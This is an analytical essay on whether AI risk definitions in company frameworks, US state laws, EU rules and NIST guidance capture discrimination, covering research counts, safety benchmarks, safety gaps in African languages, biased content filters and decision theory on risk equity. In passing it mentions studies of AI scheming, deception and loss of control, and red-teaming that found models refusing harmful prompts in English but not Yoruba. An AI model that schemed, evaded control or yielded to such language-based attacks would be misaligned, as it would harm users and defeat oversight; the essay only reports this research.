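SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, large developers must publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks before deploying powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a promise about weapons in its published framework, but not for breaking a promise about bias made elsewhere on its website.

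Anthropic keeps the legal definition of risk apart from its own. To comply with SB 53, it wrote a separate document on cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined the risk slightly differently. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The original wording doesn't cover the benefits case, for much the same reasons as in California, since the losses are too small and the model has committed no crime.

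The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code uses the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights.

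Discrimination against 30,000 members of a minority clearly concerns fundamental rights. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an older or weaker model could have made the same mistakes. As with OpenAI's novelty criterion, the case may be excluded because the harm is too ordinary. A developer that did recognize the discrimination as a systemic risk would have to reduce that risk to an acceptable level before release. In its framework for the Code, OpenAI lists only the four named dangers and says its method for assessing manipulation is still at an early stage.

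### Two frameworks that include discrimination

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, lists twelve published company policies. The policies of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere stand out because they include discrimination as a risk.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's approach. It names three familiar hazards that the most capable models may present (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and persuasion and manipulation) and a fourth, "at-scale discrimination", which it explains as bias and unlawful discrimination enabled by AI systems.

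NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, so a score ranges from 1 to 64. A hazard scores higher if it lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict. For predictability, a random hazard gets 2 points, a uniform one 1 and a localized one 0.5.

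In the benefits case, the errors are very likely (4), come and go as the agency corrects some of them (1), build up gradually (0.5) and are hard to detect (1). If an engineer calls the hazard localized because it is concentrated in one minority, the score is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9. If the same errors struck applicants at random, the score would be 4 × 1.5 × 3 = 18, so on this reading, concentrating the harm on one group halves the score.

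NVIDIA may not intend that reading, since "localized" could easily refer to a fault in one part of the software, which is easier to anticipate than a random one. But on either reading, the formula has no term for the number of victims, so it gives the same result for 40 wrongful refusals as for 40,000, whereas a framework based only on deaths and dollars at least reflects the size of a disaster.

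Simkin and colleagues claim little precision for the scores, which they say are far more useful for comparing models and types of risk than as exact figures. In their example, disinformation scores 49 before controls and 5 after, but the listed values cannot produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48.

NVIDIA uses a separate classification to set how much oversight a model gets. Models with a wide variety of undefined capabilities go in the highest of five classes, where an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment. Restricting a model's uses may move it down a class, where a business unit leader's approval is enough. NVIDIA also points to public tests for biased language and has experts try to provoke biased or harmful outputs. Withdrawing a model from the market is the last resort. NVIDIA was not developing any frontier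 models when the document took effect in August 2025, so the strictest rules for them did not apply to any of its models at that time.

Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, counts discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use of its models as a risk. This definition fits the benefits case better than any built around attacks, because nobody at the agency meant to harm the applicants. But the framework commits Cohere to less than its broad definition suggests. Stelling and colleagues gave it 8%, the lowest of the twelve scores, and gave Anthropic the highest, 34%.

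Both frameworks are evidence against the claim that discrimination cannot fit within the usual concept of risk. NVIDIA defines risk by likelihood, severity and how easily people can control or detect a hazard, and it still names discrimination as a harm. Naming it is only a first step, though, because the formula does not give a harm a higher score for being unequal.

### Laws and standards that name groups

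Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk conventionally, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act goes further in other articles, which specify whose harm officials have to consider.

Article 7 governs how the European Commission adds new uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. Among other criteria, the Commission has to consider how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect many people or "disproportionately affect a particular group of persons". These last two are alternatives, so a disproportionate effect on one group can count even if few people are affected. The Commission also has to consider whether the people at risk are vulnerable, for example because of their age or economic circumstances, and how reversible the outcome would be.

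The benefits case doesn't need this procedure, because the Act already lists systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. The assessment must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, and what the agency will do if those harms occur. The agency has this duty, and the developer of the underlying model may know nothing about it.

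An agency could carry out a valid assessment, find that the minority faces a much higher error rate and go ahead, since Article 27 sets no maximum. Other parts of the Act are stricter. The provider of a high-risk system has to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. The provider also has to report serious incidents, which include a single death or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. In California, by contrast, the death of 60 applicants in the benefits case would not have made the risk catastrophic.

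The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. For systems like the agency's, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Under that timetable, the agency could run the faulty system for more than a year longer before it had to assess it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be, and lists harms to individuals, groups and society, including discrimination against a population subgroup. NIST also asks organizations to evaluate their systems for fairness and bias and to document the results.

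The NIST framework is voluntary, and each organization sets its own tolerance for risk. An agency that followed it carefully would probably find the unequal refusals but could decide what to do about them. OpenAI cites the NIST framework as an influence on its own governance framework, whose four categories do not include discrimination. The NIST framework may also change. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the NIST framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

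### The benefits case under each definition

The table shows separately whether each definition counts the 40,000 refusals as a relevant harm and whether it gives any weight to the fact that most of the victims belong to one minority, since a definition may do the first without the second.

| Definition | Counts the refusals? | Does the unequal share matter? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | No | Losses far too small; outcome probably not new |
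| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No | No | No threat to global systems |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | No | No | Outside the listed dangers |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Under $1 billion; no listed conduct |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No | No | Under $1 billion; no weapon or crime |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | Possibly | Rights count, but the risk must be specific to advanced models |
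| NVIDIA (Simkin and colleagues) | Yes | In the list of hazards, not in the score | Names discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes, if the outcome is discriminatory | Covers ordinary use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes | Yes | Covers benefit decisions; requires agencies to identify affected groups |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Lists discrimination against a subgroup |

If the same 40,000 refusals were spread among applicants at random, every answer in the first five rows would stay the same, so the critics are right that these definitions cannot capture the difference. The EU and NIST texts also define risk by probability and severity, but they do capture the difference because of what they specify.

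A "yes" in the table also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has to act. The NIST framework leaves the response to the organization that uses it, and Cohere promises little. Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems both consider particular groups and let authorities remove a system from the market, and the Commission proposed to delay those rules.

### Narrower official scope

Two official bodies have recently moved away from covering bias. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered it. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

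They give two reasons for narrowing the report. Uncertainty about these risks is high, which makes a rigorous review of the evidence especially useful, and a narrower report can complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They say they consulted extensively before making the decision. Defenders of a narrow safety field recommend this division of labour, which depends on the UN panel examining the subjects left to it.

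The new scope covers more than catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues still discuss fraud, intimate images made without consent, effects on jobs and risks to human autonomy, and keep a chapter on the reliability of AI systems. That chapter could cover the agency's mistakes as errors without addressing why most of them affected one minority.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A single fraud or case of abuse would fall far below the thresholds in California or at OpenAI. The institute's remit therefore depends less on how many people a harm affects than on whether someone commits a crime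 or an attack, and an agency that refuses 40,000 applications by mistake commits neither.

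## Evidence on which harms safety research measures and whom safeguards protect

A developer can act on an unequal harm only if someone has found it. Company frameworks rely on tests that researchers design, so a harm that researchers rarely study will probably go untested, even if the company has promised to address it. Two kinds of evidence are relevant: counts of what safety researchers publish and measure, and comparisons of how well the same safeguard works for different people.

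### What ten conferences published

Silva's count is the largest. Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 69,290 with a usable abstract. About three quarters came from general machine-learning conferences, a fifth from language technology conferences, and 2.5% from three AI ethics conferences.

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or none of these. A related model then reread the safety and ethics papers and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second model also recorded which harms each abstract mentioned, what evidence it used and how it treated race.

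In 2020 the conferences accepted 34 safety papers, or 0.5% of the total. In 2025 they accepted 1,282, or 6.4%, and safety overtook ethics for the first time. The two fields study very different things:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
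| Draw on systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss controlling very advanced AI. Silva found no safety papers that name Black communities; there would be about 40 if safety papers named them as often as ethics papers do. Ethics researchers don't name them often either. More than half of the 254 papers that focus on race refer only to racial or ethnic minorities in general.

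The kind of evidence researchers use matters as much as the subject they study. They have often discovered harm to Black people by examining what happened when an institution used a system, as with a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Testing a model against a fixed set of questions is unlikely to reveal a problem like that.

### How much depends on the definition

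Part of this result follows from Silva's use of the narrow sense of safety found in company frameworks. Under a further rule, papers on social bias in language models are classed as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a frontier safety problem, so most papers about racist outputs could not count as safety papers, whatever they found.

The coding behind the 11% figure does not count catastrophic risk alone, or a general reference to "harmful content", as harm to people. An abstract about preventing an engineered plague could therefore fall among the 89% coded as mentioning no such harm.

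Silva anticipates the objection about definitions and offers three checks meant to be independent of the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, which terms abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

The count of safety papers that mention race depends more on the definition of safety than Silva suggests, because the definition determines which papers are counted and excludes those most likely to mention race. The vocabulary check avoids this problem by covering all 254 race-focused papers, however they were classified, and only three of them describe racial harm in the language of safety. But people writing about discrimination naturally use words like "bias" and "fairness", so this result mostly shows how researchers label their work.

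The place of publication is the best evidence of the three, because redefining safety would not change where a paper was published. Race-focused papers make up about 8% of papers at the ethics conferences, 0.6% at the language conferences and 0.06% at the general machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears. However, the count leaves out any race-focused paper that the first sorting put under reliability or general machine learning.

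To check the labels' reliability, Silva had a second model from another company recode a sample and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. It was only 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, and also 0.46 for whether an abstract framed racial harm as safety or ethics.

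Those low scores understate the models' agreement, because kappa falls when nearly every paper belongs in the same category. The models agreed on 85% of papers for centrality and 96% for framing. One of the two authors also reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the original label in 29 of 34 cases on centrality and all 11 on framing. An outside reviewer would have been more convincing, and nobody checked for papers that both models had misread in the same way.

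Both models read only titles and abstracts, so a safety paper that reports results by race only in its body counts as one that never mentions race. The figures are informative, but they describe what researchers chose to highlight, which is narrower than what they studied.

Using a broader definition of safety greatly changes the number of papers counted as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) includes robustness and uncertainty in its definition. When Silva matched papers across the two studies, the classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics but on only 27% of those they called safety. Silva had classified most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general.

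It is less clear that a broader definition of AI safety would cover more of the harms that fall unequally. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers under a broad definition and found eight types of risk, with no separate type for discrimination. The most common type was failure on noisy or unusual data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The rarest was undesirable behavior, which includes the few papers about existential risk.

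Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is now mainly of historical interest because its search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva measured. Its method also made papers on discrimination hard to find, since they searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align" and excluded papers tied to a single application, which might rule out an audit of hiring software.

### How separate the two fields are

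Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, classified the authors by keywords in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations are between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

The 83.1% figure covers only specialists, about half of the network, and leaves out many of the people most likely to connect the fields. The network consists of authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher stay within safety and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. These two percentages are consistent with 83.1% only if all three exclude every collaboration with a mixed author.

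The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many others.

Their measure of distance is more persuasive. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The separation is real but moderate. It may help explain why safety papers so rarely use audits or participant studies, since people often learn such methods from colleagues.

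### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Catastrophe hardly appears in the conference papers either, so they offer little support for critics who often say that attention to future catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. Silva assigned each safety paper a main subject, and 72% were about interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) or alignment training. The dangers that dominate company frameworks were the subject of 28 papers, or 1.3%: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on dangerous capabilities, two on keeping control of AI systems and one on biological risk.

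The study probably undercounts work on catastrophe. A red-teaming paper may test whether a model will help make a weapon, and many researchers study interpretability because they hope to detect deception. Companies also publish much of their research on dangerous capabilities in reports, which the study excluded. Still, most of the safety papers at these conferences are about making models behave as intended, which could help prevent both catastrophes and lesser harms such as insults.

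Ethics research grew alongside safety research, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers the conferences accepted. Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 to 69. They might have increased faster if safety research had not grown, but publication counts can't show whether they would have.

Silva, following Wynter, concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias is "not drawn by severity" but depends on who is harmed. The study did not record the severity of any harm, so its data cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The data support the more modest claim that safety researchers seldom study people, and that unequal harm is hard to find without studying them.

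Crowding out might also happen in public debate. Domino and Weedon (2026) complained in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that imagined catastrophes had come to dominate discussion of AI risk, and that treating risk as a technical problem pushes aside questions of rights and accountability.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one version of this worry in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI's existential risk, others read five about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits, and the rest read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

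The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect. The rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger and intended partly as a replication, the same rating rose by a negligible 0.11. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

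This is good evidence that people don't simply trade one worry off against the other, at least after reading a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a funding agency can't give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

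Critics who blame talk of extinction for such shifts still have to show that it caused them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation than the claim that such talk increases hype and investment. In its account, ChatGPT brought in the investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The decisions to drop bias from the *International AI Safety Report* and from the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute are better examples of official attention moving away from discrimination. But to show displacement, critics would also need evidence that work on bias lost money or staff as a result.

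### What safety benchmarks record

Almost all safety papers rely on automated metrics, many of which come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a definition of safety that includes bias. They found that 79% score safety mainly or entirely as pass or fail. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

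Most benchmarks measure neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. A pass-or-fail score does not reflect severity. The failure rate on a fixed list of prompts is not the probability of harm in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often real users send such prompts. Yu and colleagues give an illustration in which systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk once the calculation accounted for how common each kind of request is.

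A single failure rate is also an aggregate measure, so it can hide who is harmed and how badly. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts, a rate of 5%. If 100 of the prompts are in Yoruba and produce 40 of the failures, the rate is 40% in Yoruba and about 1% in everything else. The overall rate would be the same if the failures were spread evenly across languages, and it would be the same whether they were rude jokes or working recipes for nerve gas. People who worry about catastrophe therefore have as much reason to dislike such a score as people who worry about discrimination.

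Testers could fix part of the problem by publishing the failure rate for each group and grading failures by severity. They would need enough prompts from each group to make the comparison meaningful. The larger difficulty is that many benchmarks contain no information about who is asking.

### Safety in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of unequal protection. It compares English with ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. An AI model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then wrote harmless and harmful requests based on each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language.

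The team gave several models the same requests in both versions, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how safely they replied. The scores run from 0 to 100, and these are five of the ten models in the comparison:

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
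| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

The best model protects speakers of African languages almost as well as English speakers. The small open models protect speakers of African languages far less well, but would look reasonably safe if tested only in English. Small models are attractive where computing power is scarce because they are cheap to run, so the people who most need a low-cost system could get the least protection.

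A low score often reflects poor language skills rather than a willingness to help with crime. Azime and colleagues describe "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help because its reply is incomplete or barely makes sense. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in the African-language versions, compared with 74.1 in English. If a tester counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal, such a model will seem safer than it is. People who ask it harmless questions, such as how to treat a fever, will also get poor answers.

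*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in older models. Several refused many harmful prompts in English but none in Yoruba, though Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash performed well in both. The problem is therefore not inherent in the languages, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

The *AfriGuard* scores have some weaknesses. The judge and the top-scoring model are both from OpenAI, and humans checked only a sample of the judgments. The requests were originally in English, so they may miss harmful requests that only a native speaker would think of phrasing that way. The evidence also suggests that training can help. When Azime and colleagues trained one small model on their data, its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

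### Filters and Black speakers

A safeguard can also treat people unequally by blocking too much. Early research found this in content filters applied to African American English, the dialect of many Black Americans. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that filters trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Davidson and colleagues trained filters on five datasets and found racial bias in every one.

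Sap and colleagues also traced part of the problem to the people who labelled the training data. When told which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer tweets offensive.

Many platforms are now replacing those older filters with language models, but the concern remains. Silva lists later papers, including one from 2025 on alignment training, that found that measures meant to make models safer harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, so a team that reads only safety papers could miss evidence that its own safeguard causes harm.

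*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is a narrower test of more recent systems. Members of a community sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. The study took 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, that at least five members of the relevant community had rated. It compared those ratings with the verdicts of four general language models and four moderation systems.

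Agreement was poor, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance and the best reached only 0.04. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have achieved that accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the instructions explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use.

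Explaining the difference to another system, Google's ShieldGemma, made it more lenient towards both kinds of post. When Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language was not a violation, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Fewer Black users would lose harmless posts, but more racist abuse might get through, which would also harm Black users.

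The comparison somewhat favors the human raters, who judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the community, while systems such as WildGuard classified the text alone. WildGuard's developers also designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. The models are no longer new, and a test of three slurs does not measure how filters treat a whole dialect. Even so, the systems do worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

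The problem also affects groups other than Black speakers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that the lists of banned words developers use to clean training data also remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. Because this filtering happens before a model is trained, the model learns less from those writers.

### Users for whom an ordinary answer is dangerous

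Some answers that are safe for most people are dangerous for a few. Advice to skip meals to lose weight may do little harm to a healthy adult, but it could badly hurt a teenager with an eating disorder or someone who takes insulin. If a rater sees only the question and the answer, a passing grade means the answer would suit an ordinary user.

Yu and colleagues place unequal harm to vulnerable people among the well-documented problems that safety tests rarely cover. Only five of the 210 benchmarks address any problem in this category, which also includes failures on unfamiliar data. Of the 210, 68% use a single exchange, so the model never receives earlier messages in which a user might have mentioned an illness or their age.

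Research on AI risks to children, a clearly vulnerable group, is unevenly spread across fields. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) screened 735 records from conferences on human–computer interaction, responsible AI and security for studies of these risks to people under 18, and found few at the security conferences. The people who design technical defences may therefore not come across the research done elsewhere.

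These reviews show how seldom researchers test for the problem, not how often models give vulnerable people dangerous advice. To measure how often that happens, testers could ask raters whether the same answer to the same question would be safe for different users, such as a healthy adult, a 13-year-old and someone in a mental health crisis. If the answer were safe only for the adult, the developer could either make the model treat everyone as potentially vulnerable, which would frustrate many adults, or have it find out more about each user, which many people would consider an invasion of privacy.

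## What a total number of victims leaves out

Even a test that found every person an AI system harms would not show how the risk was shared before anyone was hurt. Decision analysts and economists have studied this gap since about 1980, mostly with examples about storms, shipwrecks and power plants. Some of their examples are stronger than the one with two policies that each harm 1,000 people, because any given number of deaths is equally likely under either option, yet the options still treat people differently.

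### Two cities and one hurricane

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, imagine a country of 100 people, half of them in city A and half in city B. If a hurricane comes, it destroys one of the two cities, each with the same probability, and kills everyone who lives there. The government has enough money to protect city A completely, to protect city B completely, or to halve the risk in both. If the chance of a hurricane is 20%, the options look like this:

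| | Protect A | Protect B | Share the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody dies | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that 50 people die | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk for a resident of A | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Risk for a resident of B | 10% | 0% | 5% |

The top two rows are the same in every column, so all three options have the same expected number of deaths (five), the same worst case, and the same chance of passing any threshold. If the analyst measured damage in deaths, the full curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single number would also be identical for all three. No measure based only on the number of deaths can distinguish the options.

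Gajdos and colleagues prefer sharing the money because it equalizes the residents' risks. Someone who disagreed would still need the bottom two rows to explain the disagreement.

In this example, sharing the money between the cities doesn't raise the expected number of deaths. Suppose instead that sharing it cut the risk in each city only to 6%. The chance of losing a city would then be 12%, and the expected number of deaths would rise from five to six. The government would have to decide whether equal protection was worth one more expected death. An official who saw only the totals would protect a single city without noticing this choice.

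### Groups and shared fates

A list of individual risks also leaves out whether the people at risk belong to the same group. Suppose ten people in the country face a 10% risk and the other 90 face none. The list would be the same whether the ten were scattered across both cities or were all the members of one minority.

Like most writers on the subject, Gajdos and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming a homogeneous society, in which the only difference that matters between people is their exposure to the risk. They accept that this assumption is wrong where people belong to families or neighbourhoods and society would rather spread a risk across many such groups than concentrate it in a few. Critics of AI safety frameworks are concerned with this kind of group, so an assessor who reports individual risks will address their concern only by also recording who belongs to which group.

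What interests Gajdos and colleagues is how many other people a person dies with. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, had worked out when an official could rank policies using only two lists, one of each person's risk and one of the probability of each number of deaths. Gajdos and colleagues reply with two plans for getting five passengers off a sinking boat. Everyone survives with probability one half under either plan. Otherwise, the possible groups of victims are:

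| | Dies alone | Die together |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Passenger 1 (1/4) | Passengers 2, 4 and 5 (1/8), or 3, 4 and 5 (1/8) |
| Plan 2 | Passenger 2 (1/8) or passenger 3 (1/8) | Passengers 1, 4 and 5 (1/4) |

Each passenger's risk is the same under both plans, and so are the probabilities of one death and of three deaths. But only one passenger could die alone under Plan 1, while two could under Plan 2. If dying alone is worse than dying with others, Plan 1 is better.

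To capture this, the analyst has to record each person's probability of dying with exactly one other person, with exactly two others, and so on. For 100 people that takes 9,901 numbers, compared with 199 for Fishburn and Straffin's two lists. A complete description would need a probability for every possible set of victims, about 10³⁰ numbers, so any practical measure has to leave something out. Even the 9,901 numbers would not distinguish the death of a whole village from the death of the same number of strangers.

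### Why fairness and catastrophe aversion conflict

In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney points out that a small group often lives with the danger from a project such as a power plant while a different group gets the benefits. He studied two preferences an official might have when choosing between options with the same expected number of deaths. Risk equity is a preference for spreading individual risk more evenly, and catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that the two conflict.

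Two people are enough to see why. Suppose they face independent risks of death *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an official gives a score *u*(0), *u*(1) or *u*(2) to an outcome with no deaths, one death or two. Both people die with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Exactly one dies with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂, and otherwise both survive. Multiplying each score by its probability and collecting the terms gives:

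Expected utility = *u*(0) + (*p*₁ + *p*₂)[*u*(1) − *u*(0)] + *p*₁*p*₂[*u*(2) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(0)]

Now compare a policy that puts a 20% risk on one person and none on the other, written (0.2, 0), with a policy that gives each a 10% risk, (0.1, 0.1). The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, so the first two terms of the formula are the same. But the chance that both people die rises from 0 to 0.01. (The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 0.80 to 0.81.)

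The official therefore prefers the even split only if *u*(2) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(0) is positive, which means the second death lowers the score by less than the first. Such a function is convex. Catastrophe aversion requires a concave function, in which each further death counts for more. If the score is minus the square root of the number of deaths, the even split scores higher, at −0.194 against −0.200. If it is minus the square of the number of deaths, the even split scores lower, at −0.220 against −0.200.

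Whatever the figures, making two independent risks more equal without changing their sum raises the chance that both people die. That chance is the product of the two risks, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as the numbers get closer.

This is a strange argument for fairness, though, because people who object to putting the whole risk on one person don't usually think that a second death matters less than the first. They have to act as if they do only because Keeney's utility function depends solely on the number of deaths. An official who also considered individual risks could prefer the even split for its own sake and still dislike double deaths. The even split would still carry the extra 1% chance of losing both people, but the official could weigh that against the gain in fairness.

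### When risks are linked

Keeney's result also assumes that one person's death is independent of another's, which is not true of deaths from hurricanes, epidemics or software faults. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop this assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. In the formula above, this means replacing *p*₁*p*₂ with the probability that both people die.

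They start with two people who face independent risks of 50% and 25%, then shift some of the risk so that each faces 37.5%. What happens next depends on how the two risks are linked:

| | Both die | Exactly one dies | Nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, independent | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| After, still independent | 14.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| After, never die together | 0% | 75% | 25% |
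| After, always die together | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row, and the individual risks are equally fair in the last three. Yet the chance that both people die can rise slightly, triple or disappear. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people, a fairer split makes multiple deaths more likely unless it also weakens the correlation between the two risks enough to compensate. In the hurricane example, sharing the money leaves the danger of mass death unchanged because no storm hits both cities.

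With more people, Keeney's conclusion still holds if the shift changes only how the two people concerned live or die and leaves the links among everyone else's risks unchanged. Without a restriction like this, there is no general rule. In one example from Bernard and colleagues with three people, a fairer split removes a 12.5% chance that all three die but raises the chance that exactly two die from about 31% to 75%. Whether that is more catastrophic depends on whether the official cares most about the worst case or about the overall spread of outcomes. They conclude that officials usually have to trade fairness against avoiding catastrophe, though a policy can sometimes improve both.

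They also mention a case that resembles many uses of AI. A better car navigation system would distribute risk more fairly by narrowing the gap between skilled and unskilled drivers, but a bug in it could make every car crash on the same day. An AI model that thousands of hospitals rely on could likewise make care more equal but cause the hospitals to make mistakes at the same time.

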